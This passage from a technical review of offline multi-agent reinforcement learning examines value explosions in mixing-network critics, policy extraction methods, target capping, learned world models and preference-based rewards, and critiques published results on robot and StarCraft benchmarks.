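Qiao and colleagues argue that AlberDICE also treats the old agents as independent. This seems wrong for its main penalty, which recovers the joint distribution exactly by multiplying the probability of one agent's logged action by the probability of its teammates' actions given that action. The criticism better fits AlberDICE's final step, which compares each policy with the agent's own logged frequencies. Qiao and colleagues did not test AlberDICE or InSPO, so their experiments do not show which approach works best.

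On nine particle datasets, OMSD's average normalised score was 126.7, compared with 87.3 for CFCQL. On 11 multi-agent MuJoCo datasets, its average return was 3,400, compared with 1,955 for OMIGA. The strength of the pull towards the data had to suit the dataset, and the published settings for the particle tasks vary by a factor of 500.

Better handling of conventions probably doesn't explain all of this improvement. On random data from the World task, OMSD scored 141.1 and CFCQL scored 68. If untrained agents acting at random produced that data, their choices were independent, so each conditional factor in the chain rule is the same as the agent's own logged policy. In that case, OMSD's lead must come from something else, such as the critic or the policy update. OMSD evaluates its critic with all agents' current actions, not their logged ones, which avoids BRUD's mismatch but again requires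 accurate values for new joint actions. Qiao and colleagues blame a weak critic for most of OMSD's poor results, including a score of 15.6 on random HalfCheetah data, where CFCQL scored 39.7.

The model of the old team's behaviour must also be accurate, because an inaccurate one can apparently lead the agents to worse actions. Qiao and colleagues replaced the diffusion models with simpler ones in Predator-prey and kept everything else the same. On expert data, the score fell from 161.4 to between 49 and 68, below the 100.2 of the IQL policy trained alongside the critic.

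Medium-replay data should be a good test of OMSD, because they probably mix many styles of play. On HalfCheetah medium-replay data, OMSD scored 78.9 and CFCQL 59.5. The nine particle datasets include no medium-replay data. Qiao and colleagues report in an appendix that pre-training on the particle medium-replay datasets failed to produce a useful critic, possibly because each contains only 62,500 samples instead of a million.

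## Value explosions caused by the mixing network and the policy update

OMSD's critic was weak, but critics can fail much more severely. In *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Lee and Zhang (2026) studied critics that combine the agents' values through a non-linear mixing network, as QMIX does. The values exploded even when the log contained only expert play.

### Three critics for the same two agents

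The main experiment divides control of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, between two agents. Lee and colleagues trained on the same expert log with three kinds of critic: a separate one for each agent, a plain sum of the agents' values (VDN), and a monotonic mixing network. The values and the training loss stabilised with separate critics and with the sum, but with the mixing network the values grew exponentially and the loss rose by several orders of magnitude for every random seed they used.

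One explanation traces the explosion to the mixer's Jacobian, which contains the derivatives ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ. An error in one agent's value changes the team value in proportion to that agent's derivative. The next training step then adjusts every agent's value, again in proportion to the derivatives, so one agent's error spreads to the others. In a plain sum the derivatives always equal 1, but a mixing network learns its weights, so its derivatives can keep growing.

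The policy update adds a second feedback loop. The actor maximises the critic's value minus a penalty for departing from the logged actions. If all values grow a hundredfold and the penalty stays the same, the penalty becomes a hundred times weaker relative to the value term. The actor can then move to unfamiliar actions with even higher estimates, and those estimates enter the critic's next targets. In the experiment, the actor's loss and the size of the gradients rose with the values.

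### Does a large Jacobian cause an explosion?

Lee and colleagues support this account with a simplified formula for one critic update:

Q_tot ← Q_tot − 2α(I − γJ)(Q_tot − Q̄_tot)

Here α is the learning rate, I is the identity matrix, J is the Jacobian, and Q̄_tot is the value under a slowly updated copy of the critic. They argue that errors grow if γ‖J‖ is above 1, where the operator norm ‖J‖ is the largest factor by which J can lengthen a vector.

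Errors grow exponentially under a repeated update if its matrix has an eigenvalue above 1 in absolute value, but a large norm does not guarantee such an eigenvalue. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix with a 5 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere has a norm of 5, but both its eigenvalues are 0. If J is this matrix, both eigenvalues of the update are 1 − 2α, so for a small α the errors may grow at first but eventually die out.

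The criterion also fails for the sum in the Ant experiment. With two agents, the derivatives are 1 and 1 and the norm is √2, so γ‖J‖ exceeds 1 for any γ above 0.71, yet the sum was stable. (Strictly, the Jacobian of a mixer with one output is a single row of derivatives, so I − γJ is not even defined for a team.)

In *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer*, Yang and colleagues give a better-defined calculation. They start from correct values and a target that is too high by Δy. One gradient step then raises each agent's value by 2αΔy · ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ, and together these errors raise the team value by about

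2αΔy · Σ (∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ)².

With two agents, the increase is 4αΔy if the derivatives are 1 and 36αΔy if they are 3. Larger derivatives therefore make the critic fit an error in the target faster. But if the steps are small and the target is fixed, the team value rises only as far as the faulty target, so an explosion requires the target to keep rising too.

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) derived a condition for value explosions in single-agent training. For a single logged action, the values explode if a rise of 1 in that action's value raises the value of the next action in its target by more than 1/γ, as in the warehouse example at the start.

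For a whole dataset, the values diverge exactly when the matrix A = γG* − G has an eigenvalue with a positive real part. The entries of G measure how strongly training on one logged action changes the value of another, and those of G* measure how strongly it changes the values of the actions used in the targets. The proof assumes that the policy's preferred actions have settled, which Yue and colleagues observed in their experiments. In one run, they used steps 450 to 500 to correctly predict that the network would collapse at step 605.

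Lee and colleagues report no such eigenvalue for the mixer, so their case depends mainly on the measured contrast between the three critics. Yue and colleagues recommend layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network and limits how far training on one action raises the values of distant ones. Lee and colleagues' case is stronger because their critics used it in every layer and values still exploded in the version with a mixer.

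Earlier online experiments suggest that large derivatives are only part of the problem. In *Regularized Softmax Deep Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Pan, Rashid and colleagues (2021) trained QMIX on a task in which three predators chase one prey. The values grew without limit while the mixer's derivatives rose. Penalising the derivatives kept them small early in training, but the agents' individual values grew instead and the team value still became extremely large. Taking the lower of two estimates for each agent slowed the growth of the individual values, but the derivatives kept rising.

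A penalty on the squared difference between Q_tot and the discounted return recorded from that point onwards stopped the explosion. A similar penalty failed when the comparison value included a later estimate of Q_tot, because that estimate could also explode.

### Why not use a sum?

Adding up the agents' values was stable in the Ant experiment, but it can give wrong values in tasks that require coordination. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step game from *QMIX* (2018). The first agent chooses between a safe state, where the team earns 7 whatever the agents do, and a risky state, where each agent picks A or B. The table shows the rewards in the risky state, the sum that fits them best when all joint actions are equally common, and the values the two methods learned in the 2018 experiment.

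| Joint action | True reward | Best-fitting sum | Learned by VDN | Learned by QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pick A | 0 | −1.5 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| One picks A, one picks B | 1 | 2.5 | 2.31 and 2.33 | 1.00 |
| Both pick B | 8 | 6.5 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

When the agents' values are summed, the highest estimated value in the risky state is about 6.5, so the first agent chooses the safe 7. The agents explored every option, so the form of the value function was the only obstacle, as *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. Lee and colleagues obtained the same result from a fixed log in which all possible patterns were equally common. A monotonic mixer can represent the rewards because switching from A to B never lowers them, although Lee and colleagues describe them as non-monotonic. Both methods would fail on the doorway game.

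Values can also explode when the joint value is a sum of the agents' individual values. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) constructs a two-state task in which the values learned by such a sum diverge for any discount factor γ between 0.8 and 1, even though the data cover all joint actions equally. To see how a sum can produce this threshold, suppose three of four joint actions lead to a state with value v and the fourth leads to a state worth nothing. Before discounting, the best-fitting sum gives a value of 1.25v to the joint action that differs from the fourth in both agents' choices. If that maximum becomes the new v, each round of training multiplies v by 1.25γ, which is above 1 when γ is above 0.8.

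The same paper proves that a critic flexible enough to represent any values that satisfy the Individual-Global-Max principle converges to the optimal values if the data include every joint action. In offline tests on nine StarCraft maps, QTRAN and QPLEX, two methods designed to approach this flexibility, did well and VDN did poorly. Flexibility alone therefore does not make a mixer unstable, and the explosion in the Ant experiment probably also depended on a narrow dataset and on how neural networks generalise.

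### Scale-invariant value normalisation

Lee and colleagues first changed only the actor's objective, dividing its value term by the average absolute value of Q_tot in the batch. TD3+BC already uses the same division, which preserves the balance between the value term and the imitation penalty when all values grow. (Their formula also subtracts the batch average. This doesn't affect the gradient if training treats the average as a constant; otherwise, the whole term is zero.) The gradients stayed bounded, but the values still rose slowly.

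The full remedy, scale-invariant value normalisation (SVN), also rescales the critic's loss. For each batch, it computes the mean μ of Q_tot and the mean absolute deviation σ, which is the average distance of Q_tot from μ plus a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. It then normalises both the value and its target y:

Q̂ = (Q_tot − μ)/σ and ŷ = (y − μ)/σ

L = E[(Q̂ − ŷ)²] = E[(Q_tot − y)²]/σ²

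Training treats μ and σ as constants, so the network gains nothing by inflating σ.

Suppose a batch has values of 8, 10 and 12, and each target is 1 higher. The ordinary loss is 1, σ is 1.33 and the normalised loss is 0.56. If all the values and targets were 100 times larger, the ordinary loss would be 10,000, but the normalised loss would still be 0.56.

The Bellman fixed point is the set of values that match their own targets on average. SVN only multiplies each batch's gradient by the positive number 1/σ², and σ does not depend on the targets. An average gradient of zero therefore stays zero, and the fixed point does not move. If the network cannot match all its targets, the solution may shift slightly because batches with a smaller σ get more weight.

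SVN leaves the fixed point in place, but training may not reach it. Lee and colleagues argue that SVN replaces J with J/σ and so makes the update contract again. But the factor 1/σ² scales the whole update, including the part that pulls values back towards their targets. In Yue and colleagues' test, A would become A/σ², whose eigenvalues have the same signs as those of A. For a given policy, SVN therefore changes how fast values explode, but not the condition under which they explode.

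SVN can still slow the growth of the values considerably. If the values would otherwise grow exponentially and σ grows in proportion to them, then with SVN they grow only as the square root of training time. Such growth might be hard to notice over the 500,000 training steps that Lee and colleagues used for simulated robots.

In the Ant experiment, the values stayed stable throughout training with SVN, and the returns over eight seeds were comparable to those in the expert data. Lee and colleagues also added the stabilised mixer to OMIGA and to MAC-Flow, the method from *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching*. This made little difference on good StarCraft data but improved the results on medium data.

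### Following the critic or reweighting the log

A critic only estimates values, and a separate step has to turn those estimates into a policy. *Behaviour-regularised actor-critic* (BRAC) follows the critic's gradient while a penalty holds the policy near the logged actions. It maximises

E[ Q(s, π(s)) + α log π(a|s) ],

where a is the logged action. *Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) imitates the logged actions, with more weight on those that are better than average, much as ICQ does. It maximises

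E[ exp(α(Q(s, a) − V(s))) · log π(a|s) ].

A larger α keeps BRAC closer to the log, but makes AWR more selective about which actions it copies.

Suppose a robot's log contains motor torques of 0.4 and 0.6 equally often, and the critic values them at 10 and 12 and extrapolates linearly to other torques. AWR's average torque is 0.5 at α = 0 and 0.58 at α = 1, and it approaches 0.6 as α grows. With a squared penalty of strength c, BRAC picks a torque of 0.5 + 5/c, which is 0.55 at c = 100 but 1.0 at c = 10. The critic values a torque of 1.0 at 16, so BRAC has found a much better action than any in the log if that estimate is right, but has over-optimised if it is wrong.

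With a single agent, following the gradient usually works better. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in 16 combinations of task and value-learning method. Gradient-following matched or beat AWR in 15 of them. For a simulated running robot, for example, it scored 131 and AWR scored 78 with the same value-learning method. The researchers concluded that how a policy is drawn from the critic often matters more than how values are learned.

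Lee and colleagues also consider the policy update important, but they found AWR more reliable than BRAC for teams. BRAC sometimes did well on expert data, but its performance often dropped sharply. They attribute this to BRAC concentrating on the highest-valued action, which can lead the team to joint actions outside the dataset. AWR spreads probability over the good actions in the dataset.

The comparison covers four ways of combining values (the stabilised mixer, a sum, separate critics and one central critic), the two ways of extracting a policy, and three ways of learning values. *TD learning* uses the new policy's next action in the target, *SARSA* uses the logged next action, and *IQL* uses expectile regression, as OMAC does. With four tasks, four datasets per task, eight seeds and several settings, the comparison required 16,384 training runs.

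The mixer ranked first or second in 17 of the 24 combinations of task, value-learning method and policy method. Ranking the four competitors at random would have put it there in 12 on average. The value-learning method made only a modest difference, with SARSA and IQL slightly ahead of TD.

That last finding is narrower than it may seem. Lee and colleagues did not test conservative penalties such as those in CQL and CFCQL, so the experiment does not show that pessimism is unimportant. They also compared the learned values only at logged actions, where the three methods should agree most. They reported the best scores across the settings they tried, and they tried twice as many settings for IQL as for the other methods.

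AWR's advantage probably also depends on the data. Agents that imitate the data separately can mix incompatible conventions, as in the aisle example, but expert data from a single trained team may contain only one convention. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks mostly have frequent rewards and relatively weak non-linear interaction between agents.

### When the policy gets stuck

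Gradient-following can also improve the policy too little. Pan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Plan Better Amid Conservatism*, found this with CQL in Cooperative Navigation, where its improvement over the behaviour policy shrank sharply as they added agents. They blame *local optima*, where the actor gets stuck on a small peak in the critic's values even if a much higher one lies elsewhere. One stuck agent can spoil the whole team's result. If each of five agents independently had an 80% chance of avoiding a bad peak, all five would do so only 33% of the time.

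Their method, OMAR, adds a search that doesn't rely on gradients. For each agent, it draws several candidate actions from a normal distribution and evaluates them with the conservative critic. It then moves the distribution towards the better candidates, weighting each by exp(βQ), and repeats the process. The actor maximises

(1 − τ) · Q(o, π(o)) − τ · (π(o) − â)²,

where o is the agent's observation, â is the best candidate found and τ sets the strength of the pull towards it.

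Suppose the critic has a peak of 5 at an action of 0.2 and a peak of 10 at 0.9. An actor that starts at 0.1 climbs to 0.2 and stops. If the search samples actions 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, whose values are 4, 2 and 9, then â is 0.8. At β = 1, the centre of the distribution moves to about 0.79, so the next samples will probably fall near the higher peak.

Pan and colleagues found that the search helped more with teams than with single agents, and more in offline than in online training. On StarCraft, OMAR improved on multi-agent CQL by 76.7% on average.

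A better search is also more likely to find the critic's mistakes. If the peak at 0.9 is an extrapolation error, the actor that stayed at 0.2 did better. OMAR relies on the conservative penalty to remove such false peaks, and its results vary widely. It did well on the two-agent HalfCheetah datasets in the CFCQL comparison. But on another set of multi-agent MuJoCo datasets, Kim and Sycara list a return of 2.4 on expert data for Hopper, where the data averaged 2,452. On medium data for Ant, they list −1,710, where the data averaged 1,419. They don't list value estimates with these returns, so the cause could be over-optimisation or unsuitable settings.

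### Capping the critic's targets

Kim and Sycara's own method, B3C, follows the critic's gradient with an imitation penalty and limits the values that enter the target:

y = r + γ · min( Q_tot(s′, π(s′)), R* )

R* is the highest total reward of any episode in the log, multiplied by a factor M that is usually 1. In the warehouse example, where the critic wrongly values reversing at 30, a cap of 12 lowers the target from 27 to 10.8. No target can exceed r + γR*, so the values cannot rise without limit. However, the cap does not apply to the actor's objective, so if the critic still outputs 30 for reversing, only the imitation penalty discourages the actor from choosing it.

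The cap is meant to make a weaker imitation penalty safe. Kim and Sycara argue that earlier versions of TD3+BC for teams needed so strong a penalty to prevent divergence that they performed little better than the logged behaviour. In partially observable HalfCheetah tasks without the cap, raising the weight on the critic's value above 1 usually hurt performance. With the cap, a weight of 4 usually performed as well as a weight of 1 or better, though performance dropped at 8. In a predator-prey task with 3, 6 and 9 agents, uncapped targets diverged faster as the team grew, while capped targets stayed bounded.

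The table gives returns for the same algorithm with and without the cap. The algorithm uses a non-monotonic mixing network. In the last row, each agent can observe only its nearest neighbour.

| Data | Average return in the log | Highest return in the log | Without cap | With cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 2,785 | 3,866 | 1,043 | 5,404 |
| Ant, medium and expert | 1,737 | 2,124 | 931 | 2,078 |
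| HalfCheetah, medium | 1,416 | 2,114 | 4,668 | 4,757 |
| Hopper, expert | 2,452 | 3,763 | 3,621 | 3,620 |
| HalfCheetah with limited view, expert and weaker medium | 2,486 | 3,863 | 1,106 | 1,103 |

The cap made a large difference on the first two datasets and almost none on the others. In the last row, both versions earned less than half the average return in the log, which contradicts Kim and Sycara's statement that B3C did not collapse on any dataset.

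On HalfCheetah, the policy's return exceeded R*, which is possible because the cap is loose. R* is a sum of undiscounted rewards, while the critic estimates a discounted sum. With γ = 0.99 and the usual 1,000 steps per episode, a steady reward of 1 gives a return of 1,000 but a Q-value of only about 100. The cap therefore stops runaway growth but can still allow a tenfold overestimate. It also works better with positive rewards than with negative ones. If every step gives a reward of −1 and the best logged episode lasts 100 steps, R* is −100, and the cap would force Q-values to −100 or lower even for the last steps of an episode.

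Kim and Sycara found that non-monotonic mixing generally outperformed monotonic mixing and sums. Without the monotonic constraint, the agents' individually best actions may not form the best joint action. This matters less here than in QMIX, because a separate actor chooses each agent's action.

B3C's results complicate the case for AWR, since B3C follows gradients and still earned far more than the best logged episode on HalfCheetah. Unbounded targets may have caused some of the sharp drops that Lee and colleagues saw with BRAC. They cannot explain all of the drops, because AWR was also more reliable with SARSA and IQL, whose targets never use the new policy's actions. Tuning may account for part of the difference. Kim and Sycara chose the weight on the critic's value separately for each MuJoCo dataset, from 0.25 to 16, and chose separate settings for each seed in the particle tasks.

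## Training against a learned model of the environment

A log records how each agent's teammates used to behave. To practise with teammates as they behave now, the agents need new data, which can come from a simulator learned from the log, often called a *world model*. Like CODA's generator, a world model produces experience for the current policies, but it does so step by step as the agents act. In 2023, Barde and colleagues introduced MOMA-PPO, the first offline method of this kind for teams.

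### Agreeing on a strategy and fine-tuning it

Barde and colleagues divide the coordination problem into two parts. *Strategy agreement* means settling on one of several strategies that would all work. The five robots in the aisle face this problem when half of their log shows them moving forward and half shows them moving back. *Strategy fine-tuning* means adjusting to one another within a strategy. In Twin Peaks, agents have little to agree on when the log is centred on one peak, but those that adapt to their teammates' scattered past actions still learn 0.24 instead of 0.61.

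Practising together can solve both problems, because each agent's data change when its teammates change. Training goes as follows:

1. Fit a model to the log that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and joint action.
2. Start from a logged state and let every agent's current policy choose an action. Feed the joint action to the model, use the predicted state as the next input, and repeat. The result is a *rollout*.
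3. Lower the predicted reward where the model is uncertain, and end the rollout if the uncertainty becomes too large.
4. Update the policies on the rollouts, then generate new rollouts with the updated policies.

The usual penalty in step 3 replaces the predicted reward r̂ with r̂ − λu, where u measures uncertainty, typically as disagreement within an ensemble of models, and λ sets the penalty's strength. In step 4, MOMA-PPO uses a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation.

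Suppose the model wrongly predicts that five reversing robots will pass through one another and deliver a parcel, for a reward of 1. If λ times the model's uncertainty is subtracted from the reward, with λ = 5, an uncertainty of 0.4 reduces the reward to −1, and the robots learn not to reverse. If the uncertainty is only 0.1, the reward is still 0.5, and they may learn to reverse.

Barde and colleagues tested MOMA-PPO on toy games and MuJoCo tasks that require close coordination. The model-free methods failed on these tasks, but MOMA-PPO solved them, even when each agent could observe very little.

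MOMA-PPO's advantage is smaller on more ordinary data. In *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) divided control of each of three simulated robots among two or three agents and compared methods on 12 datasets. MOMA-PPO scored higher than OMAR on eight datasets and higher than behaviour cloning on six. The datasets were recorded for a single controller of the whole robot, so they may contain fewer conflicting conventions than the data from Barde and colleagues' tasks.

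### How prediction errors grow

Each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, so errors accumulate. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let L be the largest factor by which the true environment can stretch the difference between two states in one step. Each step multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds at most ε, so after k steps the error is at most

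ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹).

The table applies this formula to a model that predicts a robot's position to within 1 cm.

| Stretching factor L | Error after 1 step | After 5 steps | After 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 cm | 4.1 cm | 7.9 cm |
| 1.0 | 1 cm | 5 cm | 15 cm |
| 1.2 | 1 cm | 7.4 cm | 72 cm |
| 1.5 | 1 cm | 13 cm | 8.7 m |

These are worst cases for a fixed sequence of actions. If the robots react to what they see, an error about one robot's position can also change what the others do. The factor L is large near a collision, where a difference of a centimetre can determine whether two robots touch.

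The bound also requires ε to hold in every state the rollout visits, including states missing from the log. Policies trained against the model tend to move towards states where it overestimates their return. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* calls this *model exploitation*, and notes that the resulting policy can do much worse in the real environment than the model predicted. This is also a form of over-optimisation, in which errors in the predicted states and rewards add to those in the critic.

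A better network can prevent some of the growth in errors. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which concerns single agents, reports that errors exploded in 16 of 18 set-ups without layer normalisation, and that adding it consistently prevented this. The paper's method uses uncertainty only to decide when to end a rollout.

### Short rollouts can leave values untrained

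Most methods keep rollouts short to limit the accumulated error. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that short rollouts create another problem. When they replaced the learned model with the true dynamics and changed nothing else, the scores of a leading single-agent method that penalises model uncertainty fell by more than 80% on five of nine datasets. On one walking-robot dataset, the score dropped from 115.2 to 7.7.

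For example, a robot that moves one metre per step can get ten metres beyond the logged positions in a ten-step rollout, but only on the last step. The critic uses the value of that final state in a target, but no rollout continues from there, so training never corrects the value. If the value is too high, bootstrapping spreads the error to earlier states, and the policy learns to head for the farthest states a rollout can reach.

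Sims and colleagues confirmed this in a small two-dimensional task with exact dynamics. Correcting the values of only the states at the edge, 0.4% of those encountered in training, restored good performance. On the standard benchmark, predicted rewards would have had to reach about 10⁸ to explain the exploding values, but they stayed below 10. Uncertainty penalties had apparently helped because uncertainty is usually high near the edge. With a perfect model there is no uncertainty, so the penalty disappears and the values explode.

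Sims and colleagues instead take the minimum over an ensemble of critics, much as SPaCQL does in its targets. Their approach worked with both the learned and the true dynamics.

MOMA-PPO seems less vulnerable, since Barde and colleagues found that it did better with the true simulator. This may be because its actors learn from the outcomes of sampled actions, whereas the soft actor-critic algorithm that Sims and colleagues studied searches the critic directly for actions with high values.

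### Assembling the global state from local predictions

A model of a whole team has to predict the effect of every joint action on a large state. *Puzzle it Out* (Sijia Li, Xinran Li and colleagues, 2026) splits this into smaller predictions with a local-to-global world model, LOGO. For each agent, a local model predicts the next observation from the agent's current observation and action, with the global state as extra input. A second network then combines the predicted observations to predict the next global state and the shared reward.

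To estimate uncertainty, LOGO predicts the next state a second time with an additional encoder that skips the local observations. The distance u between the two predicted states is the uncertainty. Training then samples each generated entry with a probability proportional to

exp( clip(C − u, 0, C) ),

where C is a constant and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and C. With C = 3, an entry on which the two predictions agree exactly would be about 20 times as likely to be sampled as one on which they differ by 3 or more. The rewards stay as predicted. Sijia Li and colleagues prefer this to a penalty because the model may already underestimate a reward, and on medium data for three MuJoCo robots it did give higher returns.

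LOGO generates 15-step rollouts and trains on them together with the original log, using MACQL and a behaviour-cloning term. It had the highest average return on 28 of 32 StarCraft and MuJoCo datasets, although many of its leads were within the margin of error. The baselines included CFCQL, OMAR and four model-based methods, but not MOMA-PPO.

The quality of the model mattered, and using a poor one was worse than using none. On expert data for the StarCraft map 6h_vs_8z, MACQL alone scored 16.81. Adding rollouts from LOGO raised the score to 19.13, while adding rollouts from MAMBA, a world model designed for online training, lowered it to 15.63.

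However, the main comparison somewhat overstates LOGO's advantage. On medium data for the same map, LOGO earned 18.70 with 15-step rollouts, and the best of the other model-based methods earned 17.72. Three of those methods did better with ten steps, reaching about 18.05, so choosing the rollout length for each method separately would have narrowed the gap. On expert data for Hopper, LOGO had the highest return, 1,086, but Kim and Sycara list an average of 2,452 for what appears to be the same log, so accurately copying the recorded behaviour would have earned far more.

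LOGO is also faster than an ensemble. In timings by Sijia Li and colleagues, the ensemble took roughly four to five times as long to generate the same rollouts.

However, the two predictions can be wrong in the same way. In the published formulas, neither the local models nor the additional encoder receives the teammates' actions. At the doorway, what the first robot sees next depends on whether the second robot goes. If the robots never went at the same time in the log, each robot's model has learned to predict a clear passage when its own robot goes. When both go, the combining network has to infer a collision from two predictions of a clear passage. The additional encoder learned from the same log and may also predict a clear passage, in which case u is small.

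In *MA-WAM*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly object to predicting each agent separately, because such a model does not explicitly represent how simultaneous actions affect teammates' observations. LOGO's uncertainty measure compares only the predicted states, so it can miss an error in the reward.

### Sampling from several possible environments

Sijia Li and colleagues assume that the log contains the global state, but Xiong and colleagues do not. Their method compresses the agents' joint history of observations and actions into a *latent state*, a list of 64 numbers used in place of the missing global state. The world model then predicts the next latent state, the reward and each agent's next observation.

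The log is compatible with many environments, and a Bayesian *posterior* assigns each a probability given the data. Calculating it exactly is intractable, so Xiong and colleagues approximate it by training seven networks from different random weights and keeping the five that predict held-out data best. They treat each of the five as one hypothesis about how the environment works. To generate a rollout, they pick one at random and run the current policies in it. The policies learn to maximise the average return over the hypotheses.

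Averaging across models is not pessimistic, because one large overestimate can outweigh the other predictions. Suppose all five models give single file a value of 10, while four give reversing a value of −5 and one gives it 100. Reversing then has the higher average, 16, although four of the five models predict a crash. Taking the minimum instead would give reversing a value of −5, below the 10 for single file.

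The published settings suggest that Xiong and colleagues did not rely on the average alone. They added a conservative loss to policy training and limited rollouts to a single step. With one-step rollouts, the agents never practise a sequence of moves together inside the model, and the critic has to estimate the value of everything after the first step. Every predicted state that is missing from the log is also at the edge of reach, meaning that it appears only at the end of a rollout, which may be why the conservative loss was needed.

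The table shows the normalised scores from their 12 datasets. "Full-replay" data contain everything stored during a complete training run.

| Robot | Data | Behaviour cloning | OMAR | MOMA-PPO | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Expert | 37.4 | 1.8 | 18.9 | 29.2 |
| | Full-replay | 14.7 | 1.9 | 31.3 | 34.7 |
| | Medium | 21.8 | 11.8 | 13.9 | 28.6 |
| | Random | 3.2 | 9.5 | 17.0 | 31.2 |
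| HalfCheetah | Expert | 5.6 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 19.8 |
| | Full-replay | 25.9 | 33.5 | 50.1 | 43.3 |
| | Medium | 44.6 | 41.8 | 50.4 | 46.1 |
| | Random | 2.3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 24.4 |
| Walker2d | Expert | 106.0 | 1.8 | 75.2 | 85.4 |
| | Full-replay | 22.5 | 1.0 | 26.5 | 63.6 |
| | Medium | 20.3 | 21.3 | 8.0 | 29.6 |
| | Random | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

The new method scored highest on eight datasets and second on the other four. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, it did slightly better with random data than with expert data. This makes sense for a learned model, because random data include the results of many more joint actions.

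Xiong and colleagues also propose a way to judge the model before training any policy on it. Their measure I is the average KL divergence between the true and predicted outcome distributions for logged actions. It equals the model's ordinary prediction loss minus a constant, so they can calculate changes in I from held-out data. They add data in stages and stop when I barely changes. A plateau shows that further training has stopped helping, but the model may still be inaccurate.

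They prove that the policy's *regret*, the return it loses compared with the best policy, is at most

2R · √( 1 − exp( −C·I/(1 − γ) ) ),

where R is the largest possible difference between two returns. C is the largest ratio between how often the learned or best policy visits a state and joint action and how often the log contains them. The bound says something useful only if it is below R, which at γ = 0.99 requires C·I to be under about 0.003. If five agents each choose an action that the old team took half the time, C is at least 32 for equally common states, and I must be below 0.0001. With actions that each agent took 5% of the time, I must be below one in a billion. If the log lacks a joint action altogether, the bound does not apply.

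The team also estimates regret by running the finished policy in the learned model. On Walker2d, this estimate followed the same trend as the true regret as the log grew. But a policy that exploits the model would earn a high predicted return, so the estimate would be too low in the cases where a warning is needed.

### Relying on uncertainty far from the data

All three methods let agents adapt to one another's current behaviour, at least for a step, and all three need a way to recognise bad predictions. The evidence on whether ensembles can do this is mixed. As with ensembles of critics, the members tend to disagree more further from the data, but *UNIQ* (2026) notes that the scale of the disagreement depends on the task. In *COMBO* (2021), an ensemble's uncertainty did not accurately predict the model's true error on two single-agent tasks that required behaviour unlike that in the logs.

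Even if disagreement ranks predictions correctly, someone still has to choose λ or the threshold for ending a rollout. Held-out log entries can show how disagreement relates to error for familiar joint actions, but not whether the same relation holds when all five robots reverse. Training will push the policies towards any joint action for which the model is wrong but disagreement is low.

The case for a learned model is therefore strongest when team members have to adapt to one another's new behaviour and the log is varied enough for the model to predict the results. The case is weaker for narrow expert data. In Xiong and colleagues' tests on such data, behaviour cloning beat both model-based methods for two of the three robots.

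A learned model can also be used to choose actions without training the policy. Zou and colleagues freeze a policy learned from the log and use it to generate eight sequences of joint actions. Their world model predicts the total reward of each sequence, and the team carries out the first joint action of the best one, observes the real result and plans again. An error in the model can make the team pick the worst of the eight sequences, but it cannot move the policy further from the data, because the policy is frozen. This planning gave a higher average return than the policy alone in 26 of 30 settings. It requires a central planner that sees every agent's observations while the team is acting. The warehouse robots have no such planner, and each has only its own camera.

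## Rewards learned from preferences, and the data that games require

Every log discussed so far includes a reward, at least for the team as a whole. When a log has none, people can watch pairs of recordings and say which they prefer, and researchers can then fit a reward function to their answers. Agents can over-optimise this fitted reward, just as they can over-optimise the individual rewards that MACCA infers from a shared one.

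### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The standard assumption is the *Bradley-Terry model*. If R(τ) is the total reward over all steps of a recording τ, the probability that someone prefers τ to another recording τ′ is

P(τ preferred to τ′) = exp(R(τ)) / [ exp(R(τ)) + exp(R(τ′)) ].

A recording's chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two totals. It wins 73% of the time if its total is higher by 1, and 95% if its total is higher by 3. Training adjusts the reward function r(s, a) to make the recorded answers as probable as possible.

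People's preferences between recordings do not fully determine the rewards. In a ten-step recording, a reward of 10 on the last step gives the same total as a reward of 1 on every step. And if everyone prefers single file to a pile-up, the fit keeps improving as the gap between the two rewards grows, so training has to limit the size of the rewards in some other way.

### Errors in the reward and in the critic

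Suppose the five robots' true reward is 1 per second for moving in single file, which is worth 10 at γ = 0.9, and −0.5 per second for reversing together, which is worth −5. No comparison shows the robots reversing, and the fitted reward for it happens to be 2 per second. Even a critic with no errors of its own would then value reversing at 20 and rank it above single file. If the critic also overestimates reversing by 5, its estimate is 25. The policy moves towards actions for which the reward model's error and the critic's error add up to the largest overestimate.

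A conservative penalty helps if reversing is missing from the log. But a log may contain a million steps and only a thousand comparisons, so the robots could reverse often in the log and never in a compared recording. The penalty would then do little to discourage reversing, even though the learned reward for it would be a guess.

Errors in the learned reward and in the model of the environment can also cancel, though nobody could count on this in practice. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs a single-agent case of this, in which a policy trained with the true reward and a pessimistic model earns 0.4, while a policy trained with a learned reward can earn 0.8, the best possible.

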